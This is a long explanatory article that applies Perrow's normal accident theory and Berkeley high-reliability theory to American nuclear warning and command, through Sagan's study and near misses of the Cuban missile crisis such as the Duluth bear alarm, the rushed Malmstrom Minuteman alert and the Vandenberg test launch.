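# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to nuclear warning and command

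## Two theories of accidents and Sagan's test of them

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory both come from the study of organisations and address whether people can run a hazardous technology for decades without a disaster. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in 1984, arguing that systems built in a certain way will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful the staff. High-reliability theory came out of fieldwork that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began in the mid-1980s among organisations that seemed hardly ever to have serious accidents. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan, of Stanford University, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety*, using the nuclear forces of the United States as his case. He drew much of his evidence from previously secret archives and, with some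 regret, sided with Perrow.

The accidents in question are a nuclear war that no government chose and the accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon. Neither has happened, so the two sides argue from near misses, events that could have led to an accident or to nuclear use but did not. People who agree on every fact of a near miss can still disagree about what it proves.

### From sensor to president

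Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. In the American and Russian systems, according to the research institute RAND, satellites detect the hot gases of a rocket launch and ground radars then detect the missiles in flight. The main American radar chain during the Cold War was the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which had a station at Thule in Greenland. American warning reports go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America, and its officers judge whether the attack is real. Strategic Air Command, which held the bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War, could meanwhile get its crews ready to move. If the evidence looks convincing enough, officers brief the national leader,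 who decides whether to fire back.

Satellites and radars both produce errors, so the standard precaution is to check whether both detect the same attack, which specialists call dual phenomenology. A flash of light may cause a false reading from a satellite, and the moon may cause one from a radar, but the two are unlikely to happen together. The check works better against errors that begin in a single type of sensor than against errors that enter later, in the computer that gathers the reports or in the officer's interpretation of them.

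A missile fired from land takes about 30 to 35 minutes to arrive and one fired from a submarine about 10 to 15, according to slides that Travaglini prepared for a conference of software engineers. A state that wants the option of launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack and before the incoming warheads land, must fit detection, assessment, the briefing, the decision and the transmission of orders into that time. A state that is prepared to absorb the first strike can wait until after the warheads land to respond. The computer scientist Borning (1987) pointed out that warning times this short make computers unavoidable, both to analyse the data and to control the communications, so the risk of war depends partly on how reliable the software is.

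PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reviews four incidents in which American, Soviet or Russian officers had to deal with a false warning (a report of an attack that was not happening) and estimates that each probably lasted less than ten minutes. Professional officers handled most of them without involving the head of government. In three of the four, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. Dual phenomenology worked as intended in those three cases, whereas normal accident theory predicts that such safeguards will fail.

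### Perrow's theory

Perrow built the theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A review of *Normal Accidents*, written for a course at Ohio University, retells his account. Perhaps a cupful of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary cooling water, and the leak probably set off a false signal that stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that a maintenance crew had closed two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but a reactor core keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and with nothing carrying the heat away, the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the signal to close the valve had been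 sent, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. It stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant.

These four failures took place within thirteen seconds. The operators, trained to fear overfilling the system, then made things worse by cutting back the emergency injection of water. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article summarizing his theory, Perrow adds that three of the four failures had happened before, that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and that the staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. More than half the core melted. All of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours in had not noticed what the people already in the room had missed.

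Perrow drew two properties from this. The first is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) attributes this property to the system as a whole rather than to any single part or person. It has fairly ordinary sources: equipment that happens to stand close together, components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that measure the thing of interest only indirectly. The second is tight coupling, which means that steps follow each other quickly with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the order of steps is fixed, only one method achieves the goal, and every buffer or substitute must be designed in beforehand because nobody will have time to improvise one.

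A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow contrasts it with the much more common component failure accident, in which one thing breaks and the consequences follow in a sequence the designers anticipated. He considers normal accidents inevitable only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets failures combine in baffling ways, and tight coupling removes the time people might have had to understand them.

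Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal", which describes the character of the system rather than how often accidents happen. As Perrow puts it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." His rough figures for American nuclear power, which the Ohio review reports, put system accidents at a small share of reported events. Operators filed about 3,000 event reports a year. About a tenth concerned accidents in his sense (damage to a whole subsystem or more), and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, and the public heard about hardly any of them. Complexity is also a matter of degree. Most interactions are planned and visible even in the most complex systems, but a plant where 90 per cent of them are is in much more danger than one where 99 per cent are.

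Perrow plotted the two properties against each other and placed familiar systems on the resulting chart. A selection from its four corners:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

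Charles Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where parts interact in unexpected ways and there is little time to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is only tightly coupled. It can fail terribly, and nobody can stop the failure once it starts, but people can understand what is happening. Unexpected interactions are common in a university, which is complex, but the coupling is loose enough that people have time to sort them out.

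Nuclear weapons and early warning belong among Perrow's complex, tightly coupled systems. An officer at NORAD sees missiles only indirectly, on a display that computers put together from distant sensors, and the same computers and lines may feed several command posts at once. Operators cannot pause missiles in flight while they diagnose a warning. The sequence from detection to decision is fixed, and its length depends on the enemy. High alert tightens the coupling further, or in Perrow's terms removes slack, because it joins warning more closely to launch. Borrie, in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, notes that this is why some governments and experts have long wanted to take weapons off alert.

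Perrow recommended abandoning systems with the potential for catastrophe, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He thought some systems that combined complexity with tight coupling could move away from that combination. Air traffic control, on his account, had been more tightly coupled until better organisation and technical fixes gave aircraft separate routes and more room. The Berkeley group looked for evidence against his theory in air traffic control, among other places.

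### The Berkeley studies

The group began with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, and Karl Weick soon joined them. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that a series of catastrophes, including the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster, prompted their work, and that Perrow's book was a proposal that "encouraged counterpoint", as Weick put it. They started with three organisations that could easily have failed but had not, whereas Perrow had started with accidents. The three were the Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Californian electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, in particular its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Managers from all three met for a day aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* and found that they saw themselves as facing the same problems. The researchers then spent long periods watching people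 work, because they had decided that questionnaires were of little use when nobody yet knew enough about these workplaces to write the questions.

A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures. Rochlin later tried to define the category with a list of criteria. By these criteria, the organisation must keep up both safety and performance or lose its licence to operate, and it cannot trade one off against the other at the margin. It is wary of ordinary trial and error, since the first error may leave no chance to try again. If its service or safety slips, outsiders notice and complain almost at once.

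The carrier was the most striking of the sites. Air traffic control and the electrical utilities attributed their record to long training, careful selection and stable teams, but the Navy had no such stability. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, an article on carrier flight operations by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts that the *Naval War College Review* reprinted in 1998, describes a young and largely inexperienced crew, half of whose officers leave each year, and a ship that has to rebuild its working organisation from scratch about every eighteen months. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that performance this good under those conditions was a serious puzzle for existing theory.

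Part of their explanation was that the chain of command changes with conditions. In routine work, decisions follow rank, but when the tempo rises or something goes wrong, they pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Crew members train continuously and watch each other's work under a buddy system. At the time of the research, a carrier used twenty different communication devices, so an urgent message could get through in many ways.

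The performance at these sites is real and is some evidence against Perrow, but Roberts acknowledges limits to the research. She writes that most studies of this kind pick organisations because they are already reliable, which makes it hard to know whether unreliable ones do the same things. The team studied subunits, such as flight operations rather than the whole ship or the Navy, and knew little about how each had developed. Perrow can also say that air traffic control became safe by becoming more loosely coupled, as his theory recommends, though the carrier is harder for him to explain.

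### Four conditions and what Perrow's side says about them

Sagan had to turn this fieldwork into something he could test. The Berkeley scholars later complained that he had made a theory out of what they had offered as observations, but he did not caricature their work. In his wording, quoted in the online essay *High reliability organizations*, the claim is that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". This is more modest than the belief Wallace and Briggle attribute to the optimists in the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*, that a well-run organisation can be perfectly safe. Sagan found four conditions in the Berkeley work under which organisations are supposed to compensate for these frailties. His table of them, which Borrie reprints, includes an objection to each from normal accident theory.

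In high-reliability theory, leaders must put safety first and say so clearly and often enough for everyone below to believe it. The objection is that safety is only one of several goals. Borrie gives two examples from the nuclear forces. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted proposals from Sandia National Laboratories to put additional safety devices into warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its ageing liquid-fuelled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe because they were useful as bargaining chips with Moscow. Neither decision was stupid, since each served a goal that competed with safety. The conflict is not only about money, because weapons that nobody could fire would deter no one. Bruce Blair, a missile officer turned scholar whom Borrie quotes, observed that making nuclear weapons quicker to use competes with making them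 harder to use by mistake, most of all in a crisis.

Redundancy, the second condition, means having duplicate parts, people or channels that keep a system working, or catch an error, when one fails. If the duplicates are independent, the chance that all of them fail together falls rapidly as more are added. The pessimists reply that duplicates often are not independent, and that each addition makes the system harder to understand. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that added complexity produces common-mode (or common-cause) failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards, and that every proposed cure consisted of more components. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a safety committee had insisted on adding a piece of zirconium sheet, which did not appear on the blueprints. The sheet tore loose, blocked the coolant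 and caused part of the core to melt.

People make poor duplicates for a different reason, which is that they may not report what they think someone else already knows. Wallace and Briggle retell the loss of the Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga*, whose captain mistook an oncoming freighter for a small boat travelling ahead of him. His lookouts had read the lights correctly but did not tell him, because they knew he had seen the ship. He turned across its path and eleven people died. A subtler objection is that a safeguard can encourage people to use up the margin it creates, as when lorry drivers with better brakes go down the mountain faster.

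The third condition has several interdependent parts. Authority has to be decentralised so that the people nearest a surprise can act on it at once. To trust them with that authority, leaders need a strong common culture and constant training, so that a junior officer on his own will do roughly what his superiors would have ordered. Perrow thinks complex, tightly coupled systems have incompatible needs. Their complexity calls for decentralisation, since only the operator on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small failures, but their tight coupling calls for centralisation, since events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system. He saw no clear way out short of redesigning the system, which would make it much less efficient. The carrier, with its shifting chain of command, seems to answer him, but it is doubtful that a nuclear force can work the same way,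 because no government wants the authority to launch to pass to whoever has the best information. The objection to relying on culture is that the required uniformity takes military discipline and isolation, which a democratic society will not accept in its power stations. Training is open to the objection that nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined, or what is too dangerous or too politically awkward to practise.

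Finally, organisations must learn from their own accidents and near misses, and from simulations of accidents they have not had. The objection here concerns people's interests more than engineering, since those who report an error may be reporting their own, and investigators answer to an employer. Perrow complains in *Accidents, Normal* that inquiries tend to begin with the operators and stop there, since if the operators are to blame, the plant needs only better operators. He also criticises the method of accident reports in general, because investigators find conditions A and B at the scene and call them the cause without checking plants that had both conditions and no accident.

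### The nuclear forces as a test

Sagan chose nuclear weapons because he reasoned that if the four conditions hold anywhere, they should hold there. No leader could have a stronger reason to put safety first. Congress paid for duplicate radars, satellites, command posts and communications on a scale no chemical company could match. The objection about discipline and democratic values mostly doesn't apply, because the services select, drill and house soldiers apart from everyone else. The services also ran exercises continually, and everyone who witnessed a scare had a strong motive to prevent another. Nuclear weapons were therefore a favourable case for high-reliability theory and a hard test for normal accident theory. If the kind of trouble Perrow described turned up even here, one would expect it in less favoured places too.

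Sagan's argument is good but has weaknesses. Nuclear command is both highly complex and tightly coupled, so by Perrow's structural measures the case favours his theory too. Sagan found a case where both theories make confident predictions, which is valuable for a slightly different reason. Rochlin's last criterion also raises a problem. People notice immediately when a carrier or an air traffic centre performs badly, but records of a nuclear force's poor performance have been kept secret, and Borrie complains that they mostly still are. A defender of high-reliability theory could fairly say that an organisation able to hide its errors lacks one of the pressures that made the organisations in the Berkeley studies reliable.

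We can't decide between the theories on the basis that no accidental war had occurred, since Perrow expects system accidents to be rare, the Berkeley group expects them to be rarer still, and neither gives a number. Sagan therefore examined how the system had worked. If the Berkeley group was right, he should find in the files that commanders gave up some readiness when safety required it, backups caught the errors they were meant to catch, crews corrected surprises on the spot, and each scare led to an honest inquiry and a lasting repair. If Perrow was right, he should find dangerous combinations that no planner had listed, safety devices that helped cause trouble, crews who followed procedure into danger or improvised their way out of it, and reports that became more reassuring as they went up the chain. Two chapters of *The Limits of Safety* cover the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one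 on weapons and one on intelligence and warning. Another examines redundancy through the crash of a bomber near Thule in 1968, and a further chapter is called "Learning by Trial and Terror".

Civil aviation had been using near misses as evidence for years before Sagan did. In 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, partly because of a confusing map. Investigators discovered that pilots at United Airlines already knew about the hazard, because United had a programme for reporting near accidents and TWA did not. The following year the government set up a national programme. An earlier attempt had failed because pilots and controllers did not trust the aviation regulator that ran it. The new one came under NASA, guaranteed immunity in all but extreme cases, and was soon receiving more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow, who tells the story, sees in it the conditions under which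 people will admit mistakes. Nuclear forces in the Cold War had no such programme and no outside body to run one, so Sagan had to reconstruct events from declassified files.

Perrow's theory also explains why near misses should far outnumber disasters. A system accident needs several failures to coincide, and a catastrophe needs other conditions to coincide with them, such as wind in the right direction, a spark, a crowded town and no warning. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that had the same potential for catastrophe. The other conditions were not present in any of them, so someone who counted only deaths would have judged those plants safe.

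Sagan's findings led him to extend normal accident theory. Perrow credits him with adding bounded rationality and the role of interests within and among the many organisations that make up the nuclear forces. Bounded rationality refers to the limits on what people can know and work out, which become severe in organisations where staff come and go and problems and solutions meet more or less by chance. In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan summarised his findings in three sentences: added safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures; tight coupling means that when one system fails others soon follow; and because members of organisations have "parochial interests", they learn too little from accidents and near-accidents. A squadron commander wants a clean record, air force leaders want to protect their budget, and a command that has just frightened the president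 wants to be able to tell him that the safeguards worked. These interests hinder learning by encouraging people to blame individuals, because if one careless technician can be held responsible for a scare, nobody has to change the system. Sagan thought that the organisation comes to remember its failures as successes over time.

Perrow was delighted with the book and wrote that it had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". But Sagan's additions, self-interest and blame, may have changed the theory. Perrow calls pure system accidents inevitable because nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Self-interest and blame are at least faults, and outside inspectors or guarantees of immunity can reduce them, as they have in aviation. The more of the trouble in the archives comes from self-interest, the weaker the argument that reform won't help and only abolition or a complete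 redesign will. Systems engineers, notably Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), have since criticized both schools.

### Safeguard or luck

Suppose that a computer reports two hundred missiles, an officer telephones the radar stations, the stations have detected nothing, and six minutes later everyone returns to normal duties. The optimist considers this system reliable because, when a component failed, as components do, an independent channel contradicted it and a trained person drew the right conclusion. The pessimist asks what would have happened if the telephone line had been down, the report had come during a crisis, or a different officer had been on duty. He can't find the answer in the record of the incident, because none of those things happened.

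Which theory a near miss supports depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the system. Borrie cites a catalogue of near misses, which the London institute Chatham House published in 2014, for cases in which only a person's judgement, against what the organisation or the equipment indicated, prevented nuclear use. He takes them as evidence that organisations fail. A Berkeley researcher could take some of them as evidence that organisations succeed, if the organisation had selected and trained that person and left him room to use his own judgement. That reading is more plausible where the procedure told the officer to check, and much less so where he broke the rules to do it.

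Details of an incident can help in choosing between the two interpretations of it. The incident is better evidence for the optimists if the safeguard that worked was designed for that failure and did not depend on the same computer or person than if nobody had planned it. The optimists' case is also stronger if several further barriers remained rather than one, and if officers resolved the mistake in the first two minutes of a thirty-minute flight rather than the last two. Even when the danger itself cannot be measured, records often show what the organisation did in the following months and whether the fault came back. None of this yields a probability of war, because that would require estimating the chances of a series of later decisions, most of them by people who never had to make them.

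Sagan responded by shifting the burden of proof. He argued that those who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever should have to show it without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". This is a sensible rule for policy, because one failure could kill millions, but it does not help much in deciding between the two theories. An optimist can accept an imperfect record as long as he can show, incident by incident, that something other than chance caught the errors.

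## Cuban missile crisis: bombers, interceptors and missiles on alert

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade, and six days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. During those six days, the American armed forces came closer to full readiness for nuclear war than ever before. Sagan's first set of cases comes from that period and the weeks that followed.

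### The alert

American commanders measure readiness on a scale of defence conditions, from DEFCON 5 in ordinary peacetime to DEFCON 1 when war is imminent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered forces around the world to DEFCON 3 as Kennedy began to speak. Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2 within hours, according to Burr's commentary *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*. By 24 October the command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use. It stayed on high alert until 24 November, weeks after the crisis had ended.

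Most of the bombers waited on the ground, but about 65 were in the air with nuclear weapons at any moment. The usual number before the crisis was 12, according to American Heritage. Each B-52 crew flew for 24 hours before another took over the route. Ritter (2012), in *SAC during the 13 Days of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the peak at 75 bomber flights a day, with about 133 tanker flights to refuel them. The command also scattered 183 of its older B-47 bombers among military and civilian airfields so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all.

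Air Defense Command, a separate organisation, ran the fighters meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, and many of these interceptors also carried nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. On 22 October the command sent 161 interceptors from 28 squadrons to 16 dispersal bases with their nuclear weapons on board. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history written soon afterwards by the command's historians McMullen, Volan and colleagues, calls this the first such flight the command had ever ordered.

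The order went out more than three hours before Kennedy's speech, when the squadrons were still at DEFCON 5. In the 25th Air Division, on the west coast, the director of operations thought headquarters had made a mistake, because until then the rules had allowed flights with nuclear weapons only at a higher state of readiness. The division telephoned to check, and headquarters repeated the order. High-reliability theorists would approve of the call, but it is less reassuring that headquarters had deliberately set the rule aside without telling the people carrying out the order why.

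Cloud had closed Volk Field in Wisconsin, and construction on the runway at Des Moines made it unsafe for the heavier fighters, so some of the pilots went to Hulman Field in Indiana instead. An F-106 there, presumably armed like the rest, ran into the barrier at the end of the runway, causing minor damage. The runway was short and in poor condition, the crosswind was severe, and the parachute that should have slowed the aircraft failed.

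More serious confusion followed when Strategic Air Command dispersed its own bombers the next day. Eight B-47s landed at Duluth, Minnesota, where nobody expected them. In a war, the outbound bombers would have had to fly through the air defences, so the fighter controllers needed to know their routes. The two commands were changing how they passed on this information, and the staff responsible for the Great Lakes region did not have all the routes until early November. Each command had a sensible plan for surviving an attack, but it seems that nobody had worked out what would happen if both carried out their plans in the same week.

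### Duluth and Volk Field

Late on 25 October, a guard at the air defence control centre in Duluth saw a figure trying to climb the fence and shot at it. The guards had heard warnings that Soviet saboteurs might strike before an attack. The alarm spread through the region, and armed squads at one base after another went out to look for intruders. McMullen and colleagues report that investigators identified the intruder as a large animal, "probably a bear".

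Sagan explains in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that Volk Field should have received a sabotage alarm, but a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that signalled a Soviet attack. The pilots ran to their F-106s and started the engines. Their commanders had told them that there would be no practice alerts after DEFCON 3, so they had no harmless explanation for the klaxon. According to MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII*, Dan Barry, one of the pilots, remembered in 2009 "almost expecting to see inbound nuclear missiles". A commander at Volk telephoned Duluth to ask whether the attack was real, and someone drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft.

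Each failure was small. A guard mistook an animal for a man, an alarm circuit had an unnoticed wiring fault, and a reasonable rule about drills made the false alarm more convincing. The alarm network, built to protect the bases, then spread the guard's mistake to pilots who had no part in it. This is a strong example of Perrow's interactive complexity. The system was also tightly coupled, because the alert interceptors were supposed to take off within fifteen minutes of a warning, before missiles could destroy them.

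The official history by McMullen and colleagues supports most of this account, but it places the klaxon at Duluth and does not mention Volk in this connection. In their version, the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not tell what the signal meant, ordered its alert aircraft to take off as a precaution, and recalled them before any left the ground. Duluth was the squadron's home base, but the squadron had moved its dispersed F-106s to Volk two days earlier, so it had aircraft in both places. The history may place the event at the wrong base, or pilots may have reacted at both.

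If the pilots did not recognise the signal, the fault lies mostly in their training, and better training can fix it. A crossed wire in another state, however, is the kind of hidden connection that Perrow thought care could never entirely remove. In both versions, nuclear-armed fighters came close to taking off because of an animal on a fence, as a source from the time confirms.

Any account of what would have happened if the interceptors had taken off is conjecture. They carried weapons for use against aircraft and could not have attacked the Soviet Union. The danger was to American bombers, which would have shared the sky with pilots who believed that war had begun, while controllers on the ground did not yet have full information about the bombers' routes. But for a pilot to fire a nuclear weapon at a friendly bomber, a controller would have had to direct him to it and everyone would have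 had to miss the mistake. There is no sign that any radar showed an attack that night.

A high-reliability theorist would therefore stress that the sequence stopped early and that the remedy was ordinary, since an officer doubted the alarm and made a telephone call. The Air Force also changed the klaxon system at Duluth to prevent a repetition, which is the kind of learning the theory predicts. The argument is weaker on why there was time for the call. At an inspection in August, pilots of the 11th Squadron had taken nineteen minutes just to get into their seats, when they were allowed only fifteen to get airborne. If they were about as slow in October, a fault that the inspectors wanted corrected helped to prevent a launch.

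### Malmstrom

The case of Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana differs from the others because no false alarm or malfunction set it off. Malmstrom was about to become the first base for the Minuteman, a missile whose solid fuel let it stand ready for long periods. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, writes that the base's missile wing accepted its first group of missiles before technicians from the contractor, Boeing, had finished testing them, and that no one was entirely sure the system would work. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway. Andrus said that his men had to "kluge the system", meaning improvise a solution.

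Boeing handed over the Minuteman missiles on 24 October. Crews had still been installing communications equipment the day before, according to Wright (2003), in *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis*. The first missile went on alert with what Wright calls an emergency launch capability from a single control centre. Minuteman's designers had meant a launch to require the agreement of crews in two separate control centres, so that two officers in one bunker could not start a war alone. With only one centre working, that safeguard could not operate as intended. Hallsell puts the alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October and Wright at 6:16 p.m. that day, while the account published by Air Force Global Strike Command implies 26 October. Contractors had to stay at the sites to keep the missiles working. *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) describes the missiles'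 condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

Malmstrom was an extreme case of a command-wide effort to put missiles on alert. Power wanted every missile in the inventory included, even those set up for training. Ritter reports that the crews ran short of propellant, had to get it from civilian suppliers, and received special orders to bypass certain safety regulations.

At Malmstrom, no crew tried to launch without orders and no electrical fault sent a launch signal, so there was no launch sequence to stop. An accidental or unauthorised launch would have required a further event, such as a short circuit or an officer losing his judgement, and nobody can say how likely that was. The documents show, however, that for some days an untested weapon stood ready with fewer safeguards than its designers had thought necessary.

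Andrus's improvisation looks much like what the Berkeley researchers admired on aircraft carriers. Skilled people close to the machinery solved a problem that no manual covered. Andrus was proud of this, and his years in the command had persuaded him that nobody had yet invented a weapon "that professional Airmen could not outsmart". But the airmen were also outsmarting the safeguards. The Berkeley theory depends on leaders who put safety first as well as on people who improvise, and here the leaders were pressing to get the missiles ready.

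The missiles rushed onto alert probably did little to deter a Soviet attack. Wright counts five on alert by the end of the rush, when the command already had 145 missiles and well over a thousand bombers, and it is hard to believe that Khrushchev's decision depended on those five. This weakens the argument of Power's defenders. They can say that a Soviet attack may have seemed a bigger danger than an accident in the last days of October, and that readiness was a form of safety if more missiles helped to deter an attack.

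The Air Force remembered the episode as a triumph. According to Hallsell, the Minuteman's success in the crisis helped persuade the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to approve a force of a thousand of the missiles. Since nobody fired one, success can only mean that they stood on alert without a mishap. The case fits Sagan's complaint that organisations come to remember their failures as successes fairly well.

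### Vandenberg

Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base, on the Californian coast, tested missiles by firing them out over the Pacific, and since 1959 the base had also kept missiles with nuclear warheads on alert. When the forces went to DEFCON 3, an Atlas missile at Vandenberg was ready for a test scheduled for later that week. Crews put nuclear warheads on the missiles around it but left this one with its test payload. They launched it on schedule at four in the morning on 26 October.

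Sagan found that they fired the long-range missile, from a base full of armed ones, without further orders from political leaders in Washington, who did not know about it. At the time, officials were studying photographs for signs that Soviet missiles in Cuba might soon be ready to fire. Sagan's account appears at length in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a post on Arms Control Wonk by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon.

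The trouble at Vandenberg came from two properly approved plans, a test launch and a missile alert, that ran at the same place and time. No component failed and no one disobeyed an order. The base had two of Perrow's ordinary sources of interactive complexity, because the test squadron and the alert crews worked close together and the site served both functions. Apparently nobody was responsible for considering how the launch would look from Moscow. The next day, a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on another routine mission that nobody had cancelled.

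A Soviet officer who knew about the warheads at Vandenberg and saw a missile rise from the base might have thought an attack had started. Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so it probably could not have seen the launch as it happened, and he reports no Soviet reaction. American precautions did not provide this protection, and it would have ended once the Soviet Union had such satellites.

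Optimists can fairly call this the weakest of the three cases. Vandenberg fired missiles regularly (Kennedy had watched an Atlas launch there in March), the missile flew on its intended course, and one more test over the Pacific would not have looked very strange. Krepon is also unsure about the motive. The base commander may not have connected the launch with the crisis, or he may have wanted to send the Kremlin a message, in which case the launch was reckless but not an accident in either theory's sense. Still, the case counts against the belief that leaders control their forces most closely in a crisis, because Kennedy and his advisers were as watchful as they could be, but their attention was on Cuba.

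### The bomber record

The optimists' best evidence from October 1962 is the safety record of the B-52s on airborne alert. By Sagan's account, the bombers flew about 20 million miles in about a month without a reported accident, carrying nuclear weapons and refuelling in flight, day and night. Normal accident theory would lead one to expect trouble in an operation of this size, which began at short notice and left little room for error.

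Strategic Air Command's crews had practised for the airborne alert. The command's own history of its alerts, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), reports that bombers had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert missions by 1961, as tests and as what the command officially called "indoctrination training". In October 1962 the command expanded this training into an actual alert. High-reliability theory recommends this kind of practice, and here the result is impressive. Air Defense Command's record was more mixed. For the region around the Great Lakes, McMullen and colleagues report only one aircraft accident directly attributable to the emergency, the F-106 at Hulman Field, although the dispersal bases there were short of navigation aids, adequate barriers and bomb disposal staff. But on the west coast, the command lost an F-102 on a flight from Paine Field, another of its dispersal bases.

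A month without a crash can't by itself show that airborne alert was safe enough to continue for years. If a B-52 covered about 10,000 miles in its 24 hours, then 20 million miles comes to some 2,000 flights. By a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. For 2,000 flights, that is roughly one crash in 670, or one every nine days at 75 flights a day. The real rate was very likely much lower, and the training missions are further evidence about it. The command did continue airborne alert, and crashes followed, including the one near Thule in 1968.

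Other Strategic Air Command aircraft did crash. *Strategic Air Command Casualties in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Koser, 2012) lists three RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft that crashed on take-off between 27 September and 11 November, killing eleven men. A twelfth man, Major Rudolf Anderson, died when a Soviet missile shot down his U-2 over Cuba. The first crash came before the alert, and none of the aircraft belonged to the armed bomber patrols, so these losses do not change the bombers' safety record. But the figure of 20 million miles, taken alone, makes the command's flying that autumn seem safer than it was.

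A single command planned the bomber flights, its crews had rehearsed them for years, and everyone involved knew what a good flight looked like. Most of the trouble Sagan found arose where different organisations or routines met, such as a sabotage alarm and an attack alarm, a contractor's tests and a general's deadline, or a test schedule and a nuclear alert. The bomber force was a subunit, like those the Berkeley team had studied, and its flights confirm what the team found. They don't show whether the larger system could combine its well-run parts safely, and the conflict between the two dispersal plans suggests that it sometimes could not.

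### B-59 and the Okinawa claim

Two more stories from the crisis became widely known after Sagan's book. The better supported one is about B-59, a Soviet diesel submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. American warships were using depth charges to force it to the surface. According to *Vasili Arkhipov*, a summary on the discussion site MetaFilter, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, took the explosions for an all-out attack, but another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, disagreed. Krepon writes that the three men voted and that Arkhipov's refusal prevented them from firing.

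American naval records document the hunt for the submarine, but not the conversations inside it. For those, historians rely largely on Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, whose account became public around 2002. Orlov said the captain lost his temper and ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready, then calmed down after talking with Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface. He did not describe a formal vote. Accounts by Soviet submariners differ over how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

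On B-59, an officer in charge of a nuclear weapon may have wanted to fire it, which isn't true of any of Sagan's American cases. If Arkhipov had a say because Soviet rules required several officers to agree, then redundancy worked under terrible conditions, which favours the Berkeley group. If he had influence only because a man of his rank happened to be aboard, the outcome was luck, which favours Perrow. Either way, the evidence concerns the Soviet navy and can't settle how well the American system worked.

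John Bordne, who served with an American nuclear missile crew on Okinawa, claimed in 2015 that launch crews there received an order to fire during the crisis. indubitable (2015), in *shoot the [lieutenant] if he tries to launch*, another MetaFilter post, summarises his account. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer on the site, was suspicious because the forces were not at DEFCON 1 and several of the targets were in countries not involved in the crisis. He asked for confirmation and got the same message again. The commander at the operations centre realised his mistake only when Bassett insisted that his superiors either declare DEFCON 1 or stand the missiles down. Bassett then told his men never to speak of it.

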